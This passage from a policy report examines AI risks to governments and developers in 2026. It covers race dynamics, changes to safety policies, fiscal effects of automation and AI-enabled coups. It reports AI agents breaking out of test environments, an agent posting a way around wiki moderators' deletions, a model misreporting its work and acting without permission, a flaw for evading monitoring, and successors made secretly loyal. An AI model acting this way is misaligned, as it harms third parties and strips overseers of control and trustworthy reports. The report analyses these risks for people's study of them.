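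Outsiders can't say precisely how well developers protect their weights today. OpenAI's summary doesn't list any weights among the things the agents reached. The agents may not have been close to any, since the computers they took over supported the virtual machines in which models carry out tasks. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and tightened access to weights generally. That was prudent, but it suggests that the earlier controls were weaker than the company now thinks it needs. The outside reviewers could not judge those controls because OpenAI's safeguards were beyond the scope of their work.

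The agents were looking for test answers, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a determined thief would have taken. Spies with the same access would have had more reason to look for model weights.

### Old portals, busy agents and a quiet wiki

Public bodies, developers and small organizations face different combinations of these threats:

| Body | What an intruder could take or damage | Main weakness |
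|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Citizens' records, confidential files, public services | Old systems and slow repairs |
| AI developers | Model weights, safety tests, customers' data | Large numbers of their own agents with few safeguards |
| Outside evaluators | Access to developers' models, unpublished findings | Small security budgets |
| Civil society groups | Websites, contacts, staff time | Often nobody responsible for security |

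Government agencies are sensitive targets because they hold records that people can't replace, such as medical histories. The Australian Medicare portal that was broken into held only statistics, but the same break-in on a system with such records could have been much worse. The portal was also outdated, and Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, has since asked for its data to be moved to a newer platform. *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, security advice from the Australian government's Protective Security Policy Framework, warns that advanced AI makes old systems and known flaws more dangerous.

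An earlier audit found Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to CyberMaterial. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, notes that government bodies accounted for 31% of the cyber incidents reported to the country's cyber agency in 2022–23. That figure doesn't prove that government is easier to hack than business, because public bodies may report more of their incidents.

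An AI regulator may have newer computers and fewer citizens' records than a welfare agency, but the confidential filings it holds from developers make it attractive to spies. It can also create a new weakness by giving an AI tool too much access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should treat the models they use as possible insider threats, as they do employees with access to secrets. Such a model doesn't need to break in because it already has access. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber agency, similarly warns about AI systems that have excessive access or act automatically on material from untrusted sources. A tool that summarizes documents for a regulator, for example, doesn't need to send emails or open personnel files.

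Developers can afford far better security than most government agencies, but they also run huge numbers of AI agents and deliberately include dangerous behaviour in their tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments. Developers are therefore more likely than government agencies to have an attacker already inside their systems, in the form of one of their own agents.

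Evaluators take on some of this danger when they test the same models. OpenAI has disclosed that its models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests run by outside organizations, including the UK AI Security Institute. The institute has many technical staff to handle such an event, but a small testing firm might not, and it could have to explain to an outside party why an agent on its computers had attacked them. Attackers can also steal from evaluators, as happened when METR's key was stolen.

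Small voluntary groups have the fewest defences. In a September 2026 report, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described how OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). At one minute per post, a volunteer would need about 283 hours, or seven 40-hour weeks, to delete them. When moderators started deleting pages in June, an agent posted a way for the others to get around the deletions, Fortune (2026) reports.

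OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed the incident and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. The researchers had to reconstruct the deleted pages from the wiki's history. They believe OpenAI knew earlier, because the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site that they linked to the company. Researchers cited in Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) say agents also reached at least 12 other websites. Volunteer moderators can only complain and hope that someone investigates, whereas a government can summon a company's managers to a parliamentary hearing, as Australia did.

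### Does AI help the defenders as much?

Developers argue that the abilities that make AI useful to hackers also make it useful against them. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from the espionage campaign and wants security teams to try using AI to find weaknesses and respond to attacks. AISI agrees that AI can strengthen both sides, and notes that defenders have reported major advances in using recent models to find flaws.

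Finding a software flaw protects an agency only after someone repairs it. Suppose AI finds 100 flaws in an agency's software, and each unrepaired flaw gives an attacker a 10% chance of getting in. An agency that repairs 99 of them has a 10% chance of a break-in, while one that repairs 90 has a 65% chance. Defenders with good staff can gain a great deal from AI, but an agency that takes months to install repairs may be worse off than before, because attackers can find the same flaws.

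Defenders also have less time to fix flaws. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has claimed that the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. He didn't explain how the figure was calculated, and it can't apply to every flaw. But even if the true average were about 30 hours, an attacker could have used the weakness in the Medicare portal before anyone at Services Australia opened OpenAI's email.

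Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is building an AI-powered system to protect the country, but the work may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. On the current evidence, AI probably widens the gap between well-defended and badly defended organizations more than it favours attackers or defenders in general. British AI minister Kanishka Narayan, quoted by longform.social, thinks the risk is greatest for organizations with weak defences.

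Many of the remedies are old and fairly cheap. The Australian government has told its agencies that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix basic security first, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Cyber agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, similarly recommend installing software fixes faster, restricting access, dealing with unsupported systems and practising incident response, according to Cyber Daily's summary. An agency can take these steps without knowing whether the next intruder will be a spy or a stray research agent, but it needs security staff to carry them out.

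## Why are AI developers exposed to the technology they build?

AI developers would be exposed to AI even if nobody could break into their computers. A cautious company can lose business to competitors, and a company can come to rely on models it doesn't fully understand. Courts and governments can also punish it for what its models do or refuse to do. These dangers help explain why experts in the Delphi study rated developers' vulnerability a middling 3 to 4, even though developers have more money and knowledge than anyone who supervises them. Because developers write many of the rules for their own AI, pressure on them can weaken those rules.

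### A race that leaves both teams worse off

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use a simple mathematical model to show how competition can make developers careless. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The model has these variables:

- the number of teams, n
- each team's capability, c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ
- each team's safety, s, which it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions)
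- enmity, e, or how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster)

Each team's score is its skill, c, minus its precautions, s, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is how much the team loses when another team's AI works instead of its own. When µ, the importance of skill relative to precautions, is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting precautions.

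Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and there is no disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut, which gives the first a reason to cut again. They stop when both reach 0.5, because neither can then gain by changing its own safety level (a Nash equilibrium). At that point, half of all races end in disaster and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

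The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for other races:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility and a greater role for skill both reduce the danger in these examples, but surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities increases it. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that learns its rival is close behind drops some precautions. This could be a reason for caution in publishing detailed results on what AI systems can do. The model doesn't cover what teams know about each other's precautions, so it gives no reason to hide how safe those systems are.

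Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, such as equal enmity between all teams. Other simplifications matter more for real companies. The modelled race has one finish line and one winner, but real developers release new AI models every few months, and several make money at once. The model also gives safety no commercial value, though customers may avoid a product that misbehaves. Commenters in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, raised a similar point and suggested adding a government regulator.

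If a regulator required both teams in the two-team example to choose a safety level of at least 0.8, the risk of disaster would fall from 50% to 20%, and each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.4. This supports the Delphi expert's view that weak rules endanger developers themselves.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Competition might make that commitment hard to keep.

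The company replaced this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to the reasoning in the race model. Anthropic admits that the situation had not yet arisen.

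Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such a case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

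Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the most dangerous case in the race model. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. If enmity is 1, a team that leads by 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a team that leads by 0.1 chooses 0.1. Anthropic's first promise similarly lapses as the company loses its lead. That promise may also rarely apply, because a company seldom has clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models.

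Competition was only one of the reasons for the change. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) also describes difficulty in measuring risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company has an interest in blaming its competitors when it weakens a promise, but this measurement problem would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors.

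The earlier policy also had effects that the race model doesn't predict. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and considers their cost reasonable. The 2026 policy adds public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

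But when a company leaves itself free to choose, outsiders have no promise to hold it to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any laboratory's safety promises. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, but it removed the promise before keeping it had required much sacrifice, so nobody learnt whether it would have stopped development.

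### What OpenAI's framework allows

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified the provisions of the April 2025 version by whether they demand, request, encourage or merely allow an action. They concluded that none guarantees any particular safeguard. Saeri also led the Delphi study.

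OpenAI planned systematic tests for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. These cover a small part of the 24 risks in MIT's catalogue. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership "approve or reject these recommendations". The chief executive or someone he designates appoints the group's members and can decide without the group. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

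The framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. If every developer followed such a clause, they couldn't keep undercutting each other, but a single careless company could still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level.

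Part of the criticism applies to any voluntary policy, since a company can ignore or rewrite a document it wrote. Coggins and colleagues also claim that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, citing its deletion of the labels "low" and "medium" from the framework. OpenAI said those labels had made no difference to its work, and deleting them is weak evidence of encouragement.

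A third criticism in the paper, that chief executive Sam Altman co-leads the board's safety committee, was out of date because OpenAI had announced a new committee without him in September 2024. The findings about the chief executive's power and the clause on competitors are more important and don't depend on this mistake.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has been revising the framework since the summer's incidents. The company now also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties, including those under the EU's AI Act. Authorities can enforce these duties, unlike purely voluntary rules.

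### When AI builds and checks its successor

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. In a September post, it reported that Claude, supervised by people, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and the second relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

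The February figure of under 1% allows a rough check on those ratings. If the models had wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been about 5% or more. So if Anthropic used the same method for both months, generous rating probably doesn't explain most of the rise, though the way the models rated the work could have changed between the two months. Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't show how many important decisions people still made themselves.

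Dependence on its own models could weaken a company's judgement in several ways. The simplest is that people can't keep up with the amount of work the models produce. If a company merges 1,000 code changes a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes, it needs about 31 full-time reviewers. If the models double their output, the company needs about 62, or it has to let AI do more of the reviewing.

An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, so it could catch careless slips but miss errors that model also failed to recognize. This matters most when the code runs a safety test, because a fault there can make a dangerous model look safe. The company may then use the dangerous model to help build the next test.

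Models might also distort the evidence on purpose. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems used widely inside a major AI company could have the opportunity to manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about their own safety. Once AI can automate large amounts of research, the company wants safety analyses to consider that much of the key evidence may be suspect for this reason.

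Managers at a company that gets most of its code from a model also have a financial reason to accept an innocent explanation for the model's worrying behaviour, because the company would lose much of its output if it stopped using the model.

There is little public evidence that any of this has happened. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The flaw's existence doesn't mean that agents used it, and neither case shows that a model misled a company about its safety.

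AI can also help a company know more about its systems, since people couldn't read all the records that thousands of agents produce. Anthropic plans to record all its critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees and models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. Heavier use of AI is therefore less worrying when some of it goes into checking, and when people test the checker by planting faults for it to find.

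### Fines and lawsuits

Developers are also accountable for what their products do. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, for practices it bans. The limit for makers of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover.

These fines are large, but 3% of annual turnover is only about 11 days of sales, and 7% is about 26 days. A company that expected to lose a month of sales by delaying a model might find it cheaper to break the rule and pay the fine. The Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the European market is probably a stronger threat, because the company would keep losing sales there until it complied.

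An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission's investigation extends beyond Anthropic and OpenAI to other laboratories. An investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, but it can still harm the companies because they have to produce information they might prefer to keep private.

Private lawsuits have already been expensive. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that the company had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. It announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after they sued.

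Liability makes developers more vulnerable, but it also gives them a reason to be careful. This incentive is strongest when a victim can identify the product that caused the harm, and weaker for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $2 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least three quarters of the loss.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

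Governments can also punish a developer for being too strict. Anthropic's contract with the US Defense Department barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the department wanted to use the technology for any lawful purpose and refused to let a supplier choose its operations.

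Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 27 February 2026, President Trump instead ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, so the designation threatened far more than the company's own contract with the Defense Department, worth up to $200 million.

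Anthropic filed two lawsuits, which have had different results so far. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on four of five claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and called the measures "illegal and baseless". She also noted that officials had kept discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work, which made little sense if they feared sabotage.

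On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in the other case, which concerned a different legal rule. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorized. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but considered them irrelevant. The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. It doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

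The government has a serious argument, since voters elect the people who command the army but not the people who run Anthropic. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier. But the appeals ruling could worry other developers, because it treats restrictions built into a model, one of a developer's main safety tools, as a source of risk. Companies that sell to the military now have a reason to build in fewer restrictions, though there is no evidence yet that any have done so.

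Three days before the government acted, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, yet it still kept its two limits. One company's decisions in one week are weak evidence, but they suggest that outside pressure doesn't weaken all of a developer's rules equally. Anthropic lost one very large customer and some of that customer's contractors by keeping the limits, while it could have lost its place in the market by pausing for a long time.

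### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The strongest evidence that developers still control their own work comes from OpenAI, which paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest danger level for cyberattacks.

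OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. The Straits Times reports that training resumed on 1 October, less than two weeks later, once the company had tightened security and cut off internet access.

In the same period, OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes with outside tools that might have been unsafe.

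These decisions don't fit the race model well. thezvi thinks that holding back its model left Anthropic in a strong position, and the race model predicts that a team in OpenAI's place would cut its precautions to catch up. One explanation is that the race model leaves out customers, who don't want an assistant that misleads them about its work. Altman presented the decision as part of the normal course of business.

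OpenAI also gave up fairly little by stopping, because the previous version was less than a month old and it hoped to train future models from the same base. It was under political pressure too, with AI executives due to meet Trump the next day. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a developer can stop for a few weeks, but weaker evidence that it would stop for a year while competitors caught up.

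The changes since then may last longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to employee use and again before public release. The company accepts that these requirements slow its releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, though OpenAI regards a full safety case of the kind used in aviation as a distant goal.

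A developer can protect itself in ways no other actor can. It can change how it trains a model, read the model's reasoning, restrict its access or switch it off the same afternoon. The imagined regulator of 80 people could do none of this to the model in its summary tool, and would have to wait for the supplier to act. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when its repairs were good enough to start again. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs to the weaknesses they found, so the public mostly has to rely on the company's account of them.

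Developers could reduce the pressure on each other by cooperating. Armstrong and colleagues recommend trust-building and joint projects. In the two-team example with µ = 1, where neither team knows any capabilities, halving the enmity removes the risk. If skill matters half as much (µ = 0.5), the same change only cuts the risk from 75% to 50%. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027. If that body gave its members reliable evidence of each other's precautions, it could help trigger Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors. That promise depends on evidence about *all* close competitors, so the three companies would also need to bring in any others near the frontier.

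## Could governments lose power if AI replaces human work?

A government can put pressure on an AI developer because its citizens pay taxes, work in ministries and serve in the police and army. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could slowly replace this money and labour, and that people could then lose their influence over the state without a coup or an AI rebellion. Much of this is conjecture, because nobody has observed a state that doesn't need people, but researchers can check parts of it against tax figures, job data and the history of oil-rich countries.

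### Why it matters that states need people

A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers has a reason not to mistreat their families. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep states acting in their citizens' interests. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

If AI did most of the work, ran the government's ministries and flew its drones, taxes on AI profits would fund the government. It would gain little from educating its citizens, and their strikes would do it little harm. Elections might continue, but politicians who relied on AI to draft and explain laws would decide less than they seemed to. The AI's owners would have more money to influence policy, and the government would depend on them for revenue and services.

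| Step in the argument | How well established it is |
|---|---|
| States depend on people for taxes, administration and force | Observed |
| This dependence gives people influence over the state | Some historical support, but disputed |
| AI can replace what people contribute | Observed for some tasks, conjecture for most |
| A state that needs its citizens less will serve them less | Conjecture, based partly on oil states |
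| The state loses its hold on the owners of AI | Conjecture, though the companies already lobby heavily |

In the milder version of this future, people are richer than ever but have little say. In the extreme version, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them. In either version, the government could have more money and better surveillance than any before it. It would be harmed mainly by losing the ability to govern on people's behalf, which is the second of the two senses of harm used for public bodies.

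### Jobs in 2026

AI has not yet replaced enough workers to test the argument. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, sees no evidence so far of massive disruption. It acknowledges that the market for entry-level office jobs has slowed, but thinks the case for AI as the main cause is weak. Another think tank, ITIF (2026), expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as displaced workers did after earlier technological changes.

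Past changes are a less reliable guide if AI can do the new jobs too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a calculator took over arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate, while AI can increasingly do both. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete. A calm labour market in 2026 fits both that model and a future in which little changes, so the theory is hard to test early. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, which might show a change before unemployment does.

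### How much tax would governments lose?

About 84% of US federal revenue comes from labour, according to RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025). Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American GDP at around 60%, so the other 40% of income supplies only 16% of federal revenue.

Suppose a tenth of wage income became company profits. The government would lose $8.40 of its $84. Income other than wages would grow from 40% to 46% of GDP, and if it were still taxed at the same average rate, the $16 would become $18.40. Existing taxes would recover $2.40, less than a third of the loss, and total revenue would fall by 6%.

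This estimate is rough. The $16 includes customs duties, which wouldn't rise with profits. But a large AI company might pay close to the 21% corporate rate given in Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), which is more than owners of capital pay on average.

European governments would recover more. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the average tax rate in the EU is 37.0% on labour income and 19.6% on capital income. For each €100 that moved from wages to profits, governments would lose €37.00 and recover €19.60, a net loss of €17.40. The net loss would be about €29 in Slovakia and €7 in the Netherlands.

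Labour receives 51.9% of income in the EU. If a tenth of wages went to owners of capital instead, governments would lose about 3% of what they collect from labour and capital together. Raising the tax on capital from 19.6% to 21.3% would replace the money. Even if all wages went to owners of capital, a rate of 28.6% would be enough, provided that total income stayed the same and owners didn't move their profits abroad. The political problem is therefore more worrying than the lost revenue, because people who own a growing share of the economy would have to accept a higher tax on it.

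AI should also make the economy bigger. In the main scenario that Bastani and colleagues model, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by 12%. What happens to the budget depends on what voters want:

| What the government does | Change in the deficit (percentage points of the economy) |
|---|---|
| Expands public services in line with demand | Up 0.87 |
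| Keeps services at today's level | Down 1.54 |

The first figure is about two thirds of the increase in age-related spending that the EU expects between 2022 and 2070. That would seriously strain a finance ministry but not cause a collapse. The model assumes that everyone who loses a job finds another, so it leaves out the cost of mass unemployment.

American projections are more optimistic. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, estimate that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, to federal revenue by 2030, though a shift of income towards capital could reduce the gain. According to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner found that AI improved the budget outlook in every scenario they examined, from gains for everyone to automation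 that displaces millions of workers. Greater inequality would even raise federal revenue, because richer households pay higher tax rates. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* gives an average federal tax rate of 26% for the top fifth of households and 21% for all households.

Given these studies, the "huge deficits" that one Delphi expert feared look unlikely for the next few years. The studies provide much less evidence about an economy in which AI does nearly all the work, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

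### Could a state live on AI instead?

Governments can tax things other than labor. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, suggest relying mainly on consumption taxes if AI displaces workers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* reviews proposals for taxes on computing power and on the tokens that models process. It also covers public investment funds and a tax that AI companies would pay in shares, which would make the public a part-owner of those companies.

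Data centres are large and hard to move, which makes them easy to tax. Loudoun County in Virginia was able to lower residents' taxes in 2025 partly because of property tax from its data centres, according to Fortune (2026). Tax offices can also use AI, for example to find people who cheat on their taxes.

Some of these taxes could raise less than expected. Korinek and Lockwood warn in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that AI companies that reinvest their whole surplus might report little taxable profit. They would still owe a tax on computing power, but that tax would also make useful investment more expensive. Consumption taxes depend on people having money to spend, and people without wages would need to get it elsewhere.

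Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would make the political problem worse even if the taxes worked perfectly. Taxing AI and paying everyone an income would solve the economic problem, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

Their reply is convincing against a benefit that a government can cut in any budget. It is less convincing if citizens own the shares personally, because the government would have to confiscate property to stop the payments. Ownership through a state fund is somewhere in between and would also give ministers a financial reason to be lenient with the companies.

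States can also use force. A government can send police to a data centre, and the United States has already used export controls to hold back one Anthropic model and has barred the company from military work. For now, the US government is clearly more powerful than a developer on its own territory, but its advantage would shrink if the police and the army came to rely on models from the same companies. Governments could use AI to supervise AI, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that officials would need still more AI to check the results.

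### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state is a country whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of from taxing its people. The theory is that such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, while citizens who pay little tax demand little say in government. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as their main example of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's money. According to *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, comparisons between countries since the 1970s have found that natural resources help sustain authoritarian rule.

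Comparisons like these can't easily show what caused what, because many oil states were autocratic before they found oil, while Norway was already a democracy and stayed one. *Taxes in the Time of Revolution* instead tests part of the theory by experiment. During mass protests in Algeria, researchers told some of 5,968 Algerians about their country's high fuel subsidies and low taxes. People who learnt this thought better of the government. Richer participants became less willing to protest, as the theory predicts, but poorer ones became more willing.

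Kuwait is another case that doesn't fit the theory well. Oil supplied 93.2% of its government's revenue in 2007/8, up from 88.7% four years earlier, yet the Carnegie Endowment (2008) judged that its politics didn't show the deepening autocracy that the theory implied. Kuwait has been a weaker counterexample since 2024, when its emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution.

AI also differs from oil in two ways that have opposite effects on a government's power. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so a state that automated those jobs too would depend on its people even less than Kuwait does. But governments usually own their oil, while private companies own most advanced AI, and a government that has to tax powerful companies is in a weaker position than one that owns the wells. The comparison with oil gives some reason to expect that a state with easy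 money will listen less to its people, and more reason to think that the institutions it already had matter. A country that wants to copy Norway would need those institutions in place before the money arrives.

### When nobody is there to refuse an order

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster way for governing bodies to lose power. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government or ignore its laws needs help from people such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. If AI systems that obey one leader replaced these people, the leader would no longer need to persuade anyone to help.

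In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. A third official then carried out the order, so the refusals didn't stop the firing, but they showed Congress and the public that something was badly wrong.

A large staff is a safeguard against illegal orders because more people have the chance to refuse. Suppose an illegal plan needs 200 officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing openly. The chance that all of them go along is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. If ten officials and a fleet of obedient AI systems can do the same job, the chance rises to about 60%. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so they could be a better safeguard than the 200 officials if the model is firmly trained to refuse illegal orders, but would be no safeguard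 without that training.

Davidson and colleagues worry that a company's chief executive could have AI systems make their successors secretly loyal to the executive, and that those successors might later run government departments or weapons. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until a chosen moment, though in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to detect. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover.

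All of this assumes that AI will outperform top human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. The first two dangers also require governments or armies to put AI in charge of important work. Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how many leaders would want to seize power. Experts in the Delphi study gave an average 18% chance that concentrated power would cause a catastrophe by 2030.

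Davidson and colleagues think countermeasures could make the risk very low. They want developers to train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and governments to buy military AI from several suppliers so that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. These measures could conflict with what armies want. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US Defense Department worried that models would refuse lawful orders, but a model can't refuse unlawful orders unless it is able to refuse orders at all.

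*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether the slow danger is separate from this one. It argues that stories in which people gradually lose control either rely on AI that pursues the wrong goals or end with a few humans in charge. This seems right about many versions of the story, and it simplifies the practical advice, because limits on any one person's control of the state's AI would help against both dangers.

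### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, but real people form movements, change their minds and fight back. He expects major conflict before AI is fully in place, perhaps as soon as people see it coming. The money and votes that AI attracted in the American midterm elections give his objection some support.

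Societies also adapt deliberately. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the example of pedestrian deaths in Britain, which fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. They apply the same thinking to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, without claiming to know how likely that is.

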